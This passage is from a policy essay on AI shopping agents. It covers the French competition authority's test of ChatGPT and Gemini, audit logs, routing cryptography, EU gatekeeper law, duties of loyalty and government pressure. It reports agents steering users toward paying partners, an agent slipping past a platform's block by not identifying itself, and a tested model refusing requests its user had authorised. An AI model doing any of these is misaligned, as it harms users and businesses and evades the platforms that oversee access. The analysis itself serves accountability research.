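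European competition law would give an excluded agent a better argument than anti-hacking law does, but the WhatsApp case is only a partial model for Amazon. Meta had given assistants access and then withdrawn it, so the Commission could order it to restore its old terms. Ribera emphasised that Meta did not have to build anything new. This is probably one reason why the order took months, while the Google Shopping decision took almost seven years. Amazon has never opened its store to outside agents in general, so an authority that wanted to let them in would have to write the terms, including who pays when an agent orders the wrong item.

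Neither dispute settles whether a platform may refuse an agent that openly identifies itself. At present, an agent in the United States can lose access by doing so. Comet could shop on Amazon partly because it did not identify itself, and an accurate user-agent string would have let Amazon block it. Yet shops have a legitimate use for that information, since it helps them tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's program. A law that required agents to identify themselves but did not limit refusals would make it easier for Amazon to block rival agents.

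## Auditing agents: the French competition authority's test

A hotel gets no notice that an AI assistant never recommends it, whereas Perplexity knew that Amazon had blocked its agent, and Meta's rivals could read the terms that shut them out of WhatsApp. To find out whether an assistant leaves a hotel out, someone has to ask it questions and record which hotels it recommends.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ran a test of this kind on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in May 2026. It described the test in an annex to its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on competition among AI agents. About 40 companies and other bodies answered the authority's public consultation. Such an opinion describes a market and recommends changes, but doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

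When the authority published the opinion, no AI service in France could complete a purchase for the general public. The test therefore covers what assistants recommend and where they look, which some companies call conversational commerce.

### The questions

The authority generated the questions automatically, using a written prompt for realistic questions with dates, prices and practical constraints, in casual, ordinary and technical language. Staff then checked the results by hand and kept 100 questions on electronics, 100 on household appliances, 100 on transport and 50 on hotels. For electronics and appliances, follow-up requests in the same conversation for offers with prices from French retailers added 200 questions.

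Between 20 and 30 May the authority sent all 550 to each assistant through developer interfaces, with web search switched on. The replies came with technical data listing the websites they drew on. The method largely follows an earlier study that PEReN, the French state's technical service for digital regulation, did for the telecoms regulator Arcep. In its January 2026 report, Arcep compared an AI assistant to a newsagent who also orders the customer's train tickets, and asked how open he would be about his sources and contracts.

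ChatGPT ran four web searches for almost every question, while Gemini averaged 2.8 for a first question and more than six for a follow-up. ChatGPT often translated the French questions into English before searching, which helps to explain why it used so many English-language sites. When users asked for prices, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87 percent of the time and ChatGPT 16 percent. Two people who want the same fridge could therefore see offers from quite different shops if they use different assistants.

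### Consulted but not cited

ChatGPT's data separate the sites it consulted from those it cited in its answer. The percentages below are the authority's counts divided by the number of questions in each round.

| Website | Round | ChatGPT consulted it | ChatGPT cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (discussion) | First questions (350) | 306 (87.4%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Wikipedia | First questions | 112 (32.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
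| TechRadar (product reviews) | First questions | 80 (22.9%) | 27 (7.7%) |
| SNCF Connect (train tickets) | First questions | 39 (11.1%) | 27 (7.7%) |
| Reddit | Follow-ups (200) | 171 (85.5%) | 0 |
| Darty (electronics shop) | Follow-ups | 68 (34.0%) | 52 (26.0%) |
| Boulanger (electronics shop) | Follow-ups | 47 (23.5%) | 42 (21.0%) |

Some of the percentages in the opinion are different because the authority divided all of ChatGPT's consultations by 350 and all of its citations by 200, whichever round they came from. Reddit's two citations therefore appear as 1.0 percent. The more serious error is in the follow-ups, where Reddit's 171 consultations appear as 48.9 percent, which makes it look as though ChatGPT relied on Reddit much less once users asked for prices. Its use of Reddit hardly fell. Outsiders can find mistakes like this because the authority published its counts, data and code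 and invited corrections.

Citations are the only sign users get of where ChatGPT's advice came from, so it matters to them when ChatGPT consults a site without citing it. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for nearly every question but almost never linked to it, so Reddit gets almost no visitors in return. Shops are cited much more often. For example, ChatGPT cited Boulanger in 42 of the 47 follow-ups for which it consulted the site.

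However, an assistant can open a page without using it, so the data don't fully support the authority's claim that its test confirms the importance of outside sources such as Reddit. ChatGPT also consulted a repository of scientific papers for 30 of the first questions and never cited it, and those papers probably had little effect on which headphones it recommended. A better test would run the same questions with Reddit removed from the search results and check whether the recommended products changed.

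Commercial ties may also influence which sources the agents consult. Google owns YouTube, the site Gemini consulted most for first questions, at 19.4 percent, against 8.6 percent for ChatGPT. OpenAI has had a data agreement with Reddit since May 2024, and Reddit is not among Gemini's ten most-consulted sites in either round. These patterns could reflect favouritism or simply the large number of product opinions on both sites, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

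The authority also compared how many different websites each assistant used. It counted 42 for ChatGPT and 112 for Gemini across the 100 transport questions, and 152 and 276 across only 50 hotel questions. The difference between subjects suggests that a small hotel has a better chance of appearing than a small train-ticket seller. The comparison between assistants is less reliable, because ChatGPT's figures count the sites it cited, while Gemini's data list only the sites it consulted.

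### What the results can support

The authority warns that its tests have no statistical significance and should be treated as illustrations of how the assistants behave, not as established findings. Chance does not explain the largest gaps, such as Reddit being consulted 306 times and cited twice. But the results are hard to extend to the public, because a model wrote the questions and nobody knows how closely they match what French shoppers ask.

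The procedure in the annex also includes no repeated runs, although an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant recommends a hotel in 30 percent of its answers to a question, and in 20 percent after its ranking changes. An auditor who asks 50 times before the change and 50 times after would expect 15 recommendations and then 10, but chance alone often produces a gap of five. With 500 runs each time, the auditor would expect 150 and then 100, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 30.

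Another limit is that the test used developer interfaces. The authority notes that the assistants may behave differently on their public websites and apps, and that Gemini's website seems to build in more of Google's own services. The test therefore left out the website, where Google would have the most opportunity to favour itself. The test will also become outdated as assistants start to draw on shops' catalogues directly instead of searching the web.

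The shopping experiments on agents could measure harm because the researchers had built the shops and knew which product was best. The authority was testing real assistants on the real market, where no product is known to be best, so it could count sources but not determine whether a recommendation was bad for the user.

### Concentration and visibility

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to figures the authority cites from the research firm Sensor Tower. ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors in France in September 2025. New companies can enter fairly easily by building on someone else's model, but they struggle to grow because larger competitors already have users, data and products to which they can add an assistant. Many people use several assistants, which weakens any one company's hold on them, but they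 cannot easily move their history from one to another.

Assistants account for less than 5 percent of visits to French shopping sites, though some companies that responded to the consultation expect nearly 25 percent by 2030. The authority contrasts this forecast with the experience of search engines and price-comparison sites. They also came between shops and customers, yet about 48 percent of visits to French shopping sites still came directly in the first half of 2024. News sites have more reason to worry, since assistants supply less than 1 percent of their visitors, compared with about 20 percent from Google's search and news services.

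The authority's main concern about visibility is that assistants usually list only a few options, while a search page shows ten links or more. Shops told the authority that they do not understand what gets them onto that short list. Some also suspect that assistants look at fewer sources than their developers claim. One developer countered that assistants give small shops an equal chance because they match products to the user's stated need. If so, a short list could serve both users and small shops, but the authority objects that outsiders cannot check the claim.

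*AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary of its findings, concludes that control over visibility could give developers "greater ability to steer consumer demand". The full opinion adds a way this steering could last. If an assistant directs a user's first order of coffee to a partner and then reorders automatically, the partner keeps the customer without winning another comparison. An auditor who tested only repeat orders could miss the steering, because the assistant would simply be buying what the user bought last time.

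### The six recommendations

The authority made these recommendations:

1. Public bodies should apply existing law in full before anyone writes new law. Where an innovation needs special treatment, guidelines should come first, and any new rules should be European.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in and partnerships with rival AI developers, whether users can really choose a rival assistant, and the factors that decide how agents select, rank or recommend services.
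3. AI developers should have fair access to the channels that distribute their products, including the cloud marketplaces that sell access to models. The European Commission should consider bringing those marketplaces under the DMA.
4. Users should be able to compare offers. This calls for public education, active enforcement of consumer law, closer cooperation between regulators, and technical study of agents by bodies such as PEReN, including experiments.
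5. Companies should let rival agents work with their services, and let users take their data to another assistant.
6. Companies should develop standards for shopping agents openly, so that no dominant firm controls them.

The second and fourth recommendations, which bear most directly on steering, would have public bodies monitor and experiment. None of the six would require an assistant's operator to keep records of its rankings or disclose who pays it. The argument for starting with existing law is that AI products change faster than legislatures can act, and most respondents to the consultation agreed. But existing competition law works best when an authority already suspects a violation, and the test shows that an outsider can learn little about why an assistant chose one shop over another.

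### What a fuller audit would need

An auditor would still start with test questions, some that name a service and some that leave the choice open. The auditor should repeat them many times, through both the public app and the developer interface, and keep some secret, since an operator could tune its assistant to do well on published questions.

Personalised answers complicate the testing. According to the opinion, assistants use a person's past conversations as well as the question, whereas the authority's questions came from no particular person. An auditor can create test accounts that differ in one respect, such as a history of expensive hotels, and compare the answers they receive. Real histories are much longer and messier, so an auditor using a few invented accounts could miss steering that affects only certain customers.

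An auditor needs the operator's log to see which options the assistant considered and dropped, because even thousands of questions would not reveal them. These invented entries come from a request for a quiet hotel in Lyon under 150 euros, where the assistant shows two options.

| Hotel | Price | Match with the request | Adjustment | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner chain | €140 | 76 | +9, commercial partner | 85 | Recommended first |
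| Mid-sized hotel | €120 | 82 | None | 82 | Recommended second |
| Small hotel | €95 | 88 | −10, no in-app payment | 78 | Not shown |

The user sees nothing wrong, because both recommended hotels are quiet and within budget. Only the log shows that the best match was also the cheapest and that the operator's commercial terms removed it. The auditor can then ask about that specific removal. The operator might reply that guests without in-app payment often abandon the booking, and the auditor could check this against the booking records.

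A log like this helps only if the scores explain the choice. When a model picks from a shortlist by reading descriptions, there may be no score and no stated reason. The operator would then have to record the shortlist in its original order, the text the model read, its hidden instructions, and the model version. An auditor could then rerun the choice many times, with and without the instruction about partners, and see whether the results differ.

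The record should also include ranking criteria and payments. Developers assured the authority that advertising runs on a separate system and cannot affect answers. No similar assurance emerged about partnerships. An operator's contracts would show whether a partner had bought favourable treatment, which the test's questions to ChatGPT and Gemini could not reveal.

### Proving that a request arrived

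Records kept by an operator are reliable only if the operator is honest. For one part of the routing layer, cryptography can remove some of the need to trust the operator. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers services such as OpenRouter and Zapier, which pass an agent's requests to AI models and tools. Such a service normally reads everything that passes through it. It could also send a request meant for an expensive model to a cheap one, or alter the reply, and the agent could not reliably detect this.

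Ordinary web encryption protects the connection between a client and a server. When an agent uses a routing service, there are two connections, one from the agent to the router and one from the router to the provider, and the router reads the text in between. In TrustedARI, the agent and the router act together as a single client. Each holds part of the secret keys for the connection to the provider, so neither can send a request alone.

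In the first of three stages, as the connection opens, the agent itself checks the provider's digital certificate, as a browser checks a bank's website. The router lacks part of the secret it would need to fake this, so it cannot substitute another provider unnoticed. In the second stage, the agent and the router build the request together in encrypted form, and neither sees the other's part. In one of the paper's examples, a purchase from an online shop, the agent contributes the buyer's name, address and chosen item, and the router contributes its account credentials and a discount code.

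Finally, the provider's reply goes through the router, but only the agent can read it. The router charges by use but can no longer see how much the agent used, so the agent reports the amount along with a zero-knowledge proof. This proof shows mathematically that the figure appears in the reply and reveals nothing else about it.

The system is easier to adopt because the provider does not have to change anything, but it is still a prototype. Li and colleagues report that hiding the contents of a request while building it adds an average of 0.19 seconds and 0.58 megabytes of data, or 14 percent of the time and 1.4 percent of the data. The full exchange therefore apparently takes more than a second and uses about 43 megabytes. That is a lot for a hotel search, though it may be acceptable for medical records.

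The proof doesn't cover how the provider was chosen, because the agent and the router agree on it beforehand. If a user asks for a booking through Expedia, the agent can verify that the request reached Expedia unaltered, but it can't tell why an assistant suggested Expedia. The system also assumes that the provider is honest, so a dishonest model company could answer from a cheaper model while presenting its own genuine certificate. Finally, the system assumes that the agent and the router follow the agreed steps, even if each would like to learn the other's secrets or cheat on the bill.

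| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions from outside | Services that never appear, differences between assistants, changes over time | Rejected options, payments, reasons for a choice |
| Access to internal records | Rejected options, adjustments to scores, payments, changes of version | Whatever the operator did not record or falsified |
| Cryptographic proof of routing | A substituted provider, an altered request or reply | Bias in choosing the provider |

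The methods work best together. A regulator could run outside tests cheaply and often, and demand records when a service disappears from the answers without an obvious reason. It could also use the tests to check the records. If a log shows a hotel coming first in most searches, test accounts should see the same pattern. Proof of routing is most useful to a business that pays for a particular model and wants to confirm it is getting that model.

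### Privacy, secrets and sellers

Logs of requests contain what people told their assistants about their health, money and travel. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is in tension with keeping a complete record for auditors. An operator could store the shortlist and scores separately from the user's identity and delete the exact wording sooner. This would better protect privacy, but the lost detail would make personalised choices harder to rerun.

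With cryptographic privacy, a router cannot read or leak requests, but it also cannot scan replies for hidden instructions that hijack the agent, or log what it handled. The agent's side would have to do the scanning and logging instead. If one company supplies both the assistant and the agent software, the company that makes the choice would also hold the record.

Operators will object that their ranking methods are trade secrets. This is a good reason not to publish them, but a regulator or an independent monitor can still examine them in confidence, as in the Virginia advertising case.

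Publication would also help sellers game the results, as Grimmelmann warned about search engines. According to the opinion, shops already manage what people write about them on review sites and social networks. A headphone seller now knows how often ChatGPT consults Reddit, and could reasonably conclude that planting favourable posts there is worth the effort. An auditor could limit the damage by publishing overall results and keeping the detailed weights confidential. Operators can still disclose payments in full, because a seller gains little by learning that a competitor paid for its place.

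### What EU law already allows

EU law has dealt with the same conflict between openness and preventing manipulation. A 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users required online marketplaces and similar services to publish the main factors behind their rankings and say whether payment could improve a position. They did not have to reveal their algorithms, or details that would let people deceive consumers by manipulating the results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law.

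The Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out platforms' responsibilities to their users, has stronger tools. Platforms must label advertisements, name the advertiser and describe the main factors that determine what their systems recommend. Services that the Commission designates as very large, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess their risks every year and give regulators access to data and explanations of their algorithms.

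The DSA also lets a national regulator approve researchers to receive internal data from a very large service if they study systemic risks, which include harm to consumer protection. A study of whether an assistant steers shoppers toward its partners could plausibly qualify. The service can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security weakness.

These powers apply fully to an assistant only after the Commission designates it. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had passed 45 million users in the EU. In July 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large platform or search engine. By then it had designated 26 platforms and two search engines.

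The DMA was at a similar stage. In July 2026 no AI service had a designation of its own, though Commission staff had written in April that several DMA duties already applied to some AI technologies and that they would consider designating virtual assistants. The DMA also lets the Commission spell out what a gatekeeper's duty means in practice, as it did for Google's Android. The French authority sees this as a quick way to adapt existing rules to AI.

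These laws fit agent registries less well. The DSA's strictest duties depend on the number of users, but a registry receives its requests from software. Its operator could argue that the people behind those requests use the assistants, not the registry, and that the registry therefore has hardly any users.

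## Rules proposed for companies that route agents' requests

EU law already gives regulators some means of inspecting a large AI assistant, but it does not specify whose interests the assistant must serve. Campaigners, academics and companies have proposed rules that would do so, while some economists and lawyers want regulators to wait. If a rule is strong enough to stop companies from steering agents, a government could also use it to steer them.

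### Treating assistants as gatekeepers

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that AI agents could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. Colville, who works for the institute, thinks these companies could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and set individual prices using information their agents hold about each buyer. The institute wants the European Commission to bring the dominant assistants and agents under the DMA immediately. It also wants new duties for AI, including limits on discriminatory terms for access to models.

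The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), dated 28 April, concluded that the Digital Markets Act does not need amending. The Commission promised to assess further whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants under the Act.

Virtual assistants are on the DMA's list of services that can make a company a gatekeeper, so the Commission could designate one without new legislation. By April it had designated 23 services, none of them virtual assistants. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, in response, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". An agent that books a room through Expedia easily fits this definition. A chatbot that only answers from its training data fits less well, and a registry that returns a list to other software may not fit at all.

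Goehsl (2026), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, reads the DMA's list more narrowly and concludes that these AI services fall under none of its categories. One solution Goehsl suggests is a general definition of the services that the DMA covers. Another is to let the Commission add new categories itself, as it can with the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

Timing is another obstacle. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI reported reaching the user threshold only in late 2025, so the presumption would probably not apply to ChatGPT before 2028. The Commission can designate a company sooner after a market investigation. But if it finds that the company is only on its way to an entrenched position,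 it can impose only some of the duties, which do not include the ban on self-preferencing.

Full designation would matter most for ranking. The DMA's definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants, even when they present a single result. An assistant that named one hotel therefore could not favour its owner's booking service over a competitor's, and would have to choose on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The Commission would still need internal records to prove a breach.

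Some duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) help rival agents even if the Commission designates no virtual assistant. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), a think tank report by Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer, distinguishes between a phone's operating system that shuts out agents and an agent that becomes a gatekeeper itself. The DMA already covers the operating system. According to the report, its owner must let users uninstall a pre-installed agent that is not essential, and must give competing agents the same access to the phone's features as its own. If the Commission designated the owner's agent as a virtual assistant, the owner would also have to show users a screen for choosing another.

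The Commission applied the access duty to Android on 16 July 2026, requiring Google to open 11 features to rival AI services. This can give another company access to private information and the power to act on it. To move a meeting, for example, an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea, 2026), written for a network of free-market think tanks before the decision, argued that such access would conflict with EU rules on cybersecurity and data protection, and proposed granting it in tiers.

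Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, replies that a competing assistant may protect privacy better, for example by processing data on the phone. She wants regulators to judge a security objection on its merits, whatever the commercial motive behind it, and to check whether the phone's maker applies the same safeguards to its own assistant. This should expose objections that are only pretexts. For example, if Google's assistant can read email without a check that every competitor has to pass, Google would have to explain the difference.

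In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, the British counterpart of a gatekeeper designation. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in those AI features, and to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. The authority writes separate requirements for each company, so it could tailor a rule to assistants more easily than the Commission can, but it would have to designate an assistant first.

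### A duty to act for the user

A duty of loyalty would protect the person who gives an agent its task, whereas gatekeeper duties mainly protect competing businesses. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty as fiduciaries, whom the law requires to put their clients' interests first. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose fiduciary duties for both the company that trains an agent's model and the company that offers the agent, especially in areas such as finance and health. Both would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest.

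They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because consumers need time, attention and a real alternative to act on it, and may never see the options the agent passed over. Their example is Amazon, which in May 2026 combined Buy for Me with shopping histories and preferences in an agent called Alexa for Shopping. The company does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

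The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce part of such a duty now, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. But the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite are about companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The FTC's endorsement guidelines also require people to disclose connections that could affect how much weight a recommendation deserves, though it is unclear how the FTC would apply the guidelines to AI agents.

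Under Senator Warner's draft bill of June 2026, companies that offer agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The bill, which remains a discussion draft, would also prohibit an agent from acting to benefit its provider at the user's expense. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* allows a weaker alternative, in which an agent may serve a company as long as users understand that it does.

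Companies could take on a duty of loyalty by contract, without legislation from Congress. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and Stanford University are working on this in a project called Loyal Agents. According to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa took part in a workshop, so some of the companies that the duty would bind are helping to define it.

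*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Greenwood suggests that companies building agents on these models instead promise specific behaviour, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it. Legal software companies already accept a limited duty of this kind, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for their clients' confidences. A court could enforce the promise as an ordinary contract, but only against companies that choose to make it.

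Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small older model, a contract that spelled out its duties and ran it through 47 scenarios to test whether an agent would keep such promises. It passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In one kind of failure, the agent was too cautious and refused a request that the user had authorised. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a seller's payment affected the agent's choice. The model passed all three, but three tests are too few to predict its behaviour over thousands of purchases.

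Other experiments have found that models favour sponsored products when their operator's instructions encourage it. How well a model serves its user may therefore depend largely on its hidden instructions, so a duty of loyalty would have to bind whoever writes them.

Kolt (2026) gives the most serious reason to doubt that a duty of loyalty would work. It argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to keep a human agent loyal, might not work on AI agents, because people cannot interpret their decisions and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. If a user complains that an assistant steered them to an expensive hotel, a court may be unable to establish why the assistant chose it. Enforcing loyalty would therefore depend on the same records as an audit.

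The duty of loyalty would also have to cover much more than price, because an assistant that chooses someone's news cannot fulfil it just by finding the lowest price. Colville, citing *Dilemmas of Delegation* by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says the companies want to become a "universal digital intermediary" for shopping, news and public services.

### What stockbrokers' duties achieved

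Stockbrokers owe a narrower duty that regulators have enforced for decades. A customer who orders 100 shares usually leaves the broker to decide where to send the order. Some trading firms pay brokers to send them orders, a practice called payment for order flow. American rules let brokers take the money but require them to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer gets as favourable a price as conditions allow. This duty, called best execution, governs how carefully the broker searches, so a broker that checks properly but misses a better price has not broken it.

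A hypothetical hotel booking illustrates the conflict of interest. Two sites offer the same room, and each is willing to accept €118 for it. One charges the user €120 and pays the agent's owner €2, while the other charges €128 and pays €10. The user pays €8 more at the second site, all of which goes to the agent's owner.

The trading app Robinhood made much the same choice, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. One trading firm told Robinhood that large brokers typically got four times as much in better prices for their customers as they took in payments, but Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse. The SEC calculated that worse prices cost customers $34.1 million, even after subtracting what they saved on commissions. In December 2020 Robinhood agreed to pay $65 million, without admitting the findings.

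But payments do not always explain bad prices. Christopher Schwarz, Brad Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 identical orders simultaneously through six brokerage accounts. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07 percent to 0.46 percent, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000 of shares. Differences in payment for order flow could not explain this gap, so a ban on payments would have left much of it in place. The researchers found the gap only by placing test orders.

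The EU banned the payments, with a transition period that ended in June 2026. The SEC proposed a stricter rule on best execution in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

The table shows how brokers' duties might carry over to agents.

| Brokers' duty | Agent told to buy a particular product | Agent told to find a quiet hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Search with reasonable diligence | Compare total prices at several sellers | Compare several hotels that meet the request |
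| Check the result against the best public price | Possible where sellers show everyone the same price | No equivalent, because hotels differ |
| Publish where orders go and who pays for them | Report each seller's share and commission | The same |
| Review results regularly | Place test orders | Repeat test requests |

People may be charged different prices for identical goods, so an agent could search diligently and still be unable to tell whether its user was paying more than others. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop in Washington, the same dozen eggs had four different prices, with a difference of 80 cents between the highest and lowest. Instacart said its price tests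 were random and stopped them within two weeks of the report.

Best execution suits repeat purchases of standard goods. The broker's duty to report payments would also work for open requests, such as finding a good hotel, because a commission can be reported even when no option is clearly best.

### Open standards and portable preferences

Other proposals would make it easier for agents and their users to leave an intermediary, rather than regulate which services it chooses. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, wants agents to find businesses through an open naming system modelled on the one for websites. He argues that browsers never decided which legitimate sites people could reach or charged businesses to be found. Sine is the chief legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and helped launch the Agentic Resource Discovery specification. His article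 does not mention GoDaddy's role in the specification.

An open name service, like any name index, would help only an agent that already knew which business it wanted. Sine accepts that AI companies are taking over from search engines, but the service would not govern how those companies rank results.

Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of shared systems, which they call agent infrastructure. Some would link an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, as a licence plate links a car to its driver. Others would certify what an agent does with data, or give agents their own channel into a service such as Airbnb. A third kind would deal with mistakes by letting people intervene before an agent acts or undo its actions afterwards.

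Identity systems help only if many companies recognise them, so a large assistant could weaken them by staying out. Tools for intervening in or reversing an agent's actions are useful immediately, even if few companies adopt them. For example, before paying for a hotel, an assistant could show its user the hotels it rejected, without any agreement from the hotels or a registry. But its owner would have to choose to do this, and standards bodies cannot compel anyone to adopt their standards.

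Portability is the part of this programme that a regulator can already enforce, at least against gatekeepers. The European Commission's *DMA Review* reports that more than 40 companies, mostly small ones, have built services on the DMA's rules for moving personal data. It also attributes significant growth at some smaller providers in France and Germany to screens that ask people to choose a browser or search engine. The providers reported that growth themselves, and the Commission has an interest in showing that its law works.

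A similar screen could let people choose an assistant, but a choice of registry would be less useful because most people will never see a registry and have no way to compare two of them. A developer or employer could choose a registry more sensibly, and the federation built into Agentic Resource Discovery would then have more effect.

Users would also need to take their preferences with them when they switch assistants. Greenwood's test used a separate file that recorded the user's spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and preferences, and how much the agent could do unasked. Users could move such a file to another assistant far more easily than years of conversation, and it would reveal less about them. It would not reproduce everything the old assistant had learned, so users would still lose something by switching.

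### The case for waiting

Those who favour restraint argue that agents are changing too quickly for new rules. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from ICLE, a research centre generally sceptical of intervention, argues that the DMA reflects an older market centred on Big Tech and could soon be out of date. A second law written around the assistants of 2026 could become outdated in the same way.

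Existing law has also worked better than critics sometimes suggest. Bostoen and Krämer found the DMA "surprisingly well-suited" to the near-term risks. Their report lists Meta among its supporters. Meta has interests on both sides, as a gatekeeper and as the maker of an agent that needs access to other companies' sites. The WhatsApp order needed only ordinary competition law, and the French competition authority also wants public bodies to start with existing law.

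Competition also supports the case, because six large companies offer rival agents and even Colville accepts that easy switching lowers the risk. But competition does not ensure that any assistant discloses its commissions honestly, since users rarely see the options they missed.

The best evidence that early rules can entrench large companies comes from the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15 percent. The market for their services became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google's share grew relative to smaller competitors. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many outside companies as before, so at least part of the effect was temporary.

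This evidence counts more against a duty of loyalty for every agent, or compulsory registration with the FTC, than against rules like the DMA. Those two proposals would be closer to the data protection law, which bound small companies as well as large ones, whereas the DMA puts compliance duties only on gatekeepers. A start-up might have to hire lawyers to prove its loyalty, while a large competitor could spread the same cost over hundreds of millions of users.

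Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, concludes from past enforcement that it is far better to prevent market power in AI services from forming than to correct it afterwards. If a rule for AI assistants came as late as the final Google Shopping judgment did for comparison sites, there might be no rivals left to protect. Waiting is safer where regulators can still repair the damage, but an operator's failure to record its rankings is among the hardest problems to fix later.

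### When a government does the steering

Governments have already told intermediaries what to promote and what to hide. Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require recommendation services to show content that fits "mainstream" values in prominent positions, such as home pages and lists of popular searches. When the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, the European Commission told Google that the ban covered search results. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, after the US attorney general demanded it. The app's developer sued the officials, but Apple did not.

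The Chinese rule and the European ban were published law, while the American demand was a request that Apple could have refused. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that US officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech, but that protection does little when the company gives in without challenging the demand.

The same pressure on an agent would be harder to notice. Users complain when an app disappears from a store, but they may not notice when an assistant stops citing one newspaper and cites another instead. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Küsters warns that the few companies behind chatbots could control political convictions as well as purchases, and calls for independent audits and "democratic control mechanisms". An audit could uncover political pressure, but a government could also use a control mechanism to apply it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) envisages agents protecting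 people too, by detecting manipulation and helping citizens resist overreach by companies or governments.

Gatekeeper duties reduce the danger if they keep several assistants in the market, since a government then has to pressure all of them. They also give the European Commission detailed power over how a platform works, though only for reasons of competition and fairness. Foreign governments can also pressure the regulator. The Open Markets Institute is concerned about reports that the Commission has delayed decisions under the Digital Markets Act for fear of retaliation by the Trump administration.

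A duty of loyalty would give a company a legal reason to refuse an informal request to hide a relevant source, because doing so would harm its user, but it would not protect the company against a binding order. Under Warner's registry, an administration could withhold trusted status from an agent whose answers it disliked. The president dismissed both of the FTC's Democratic commissioners in 2025, so the agency's independence offers limited reassurance. Clear registration criteria and a right to appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

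Governments have tried to control open naming systems through the organisations that run them, and have sometimes been refused. American authorities have seized many .com addresses through court orders to Verisign, the company that runs .com. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, to revoke Russia's national domains, and ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working. The operator of an index of agents' names would face similar demands, and its response would depend on who it was and which country it was in. Governments would also demand access to the identity links that Chan and colleagues propose, because these could show which person was behind an agent. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access to authorised parties, but a government can usually make itself an authorised party.

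Regulatory restraint gives governments no new way to exert pressure, but it would leave the existing ways concentrated in a few companies. The three companies that dominate the market for AI agents are all American, so Europe could face pressure through them. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) discusses European efforts to reduce the risk of "technological coercion" by Washington.

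A duty to publish government requests would help under any of these regimes. The Commission's message about RT and Sputnik became public because Google passed it to Lumen, a database of removal requests. An assistant's owner could likewise publish each official request to promote or hide a source, with a delay where a court required secrecy. Auditors could then check whether the assistant's answers had changed on the date of the request.
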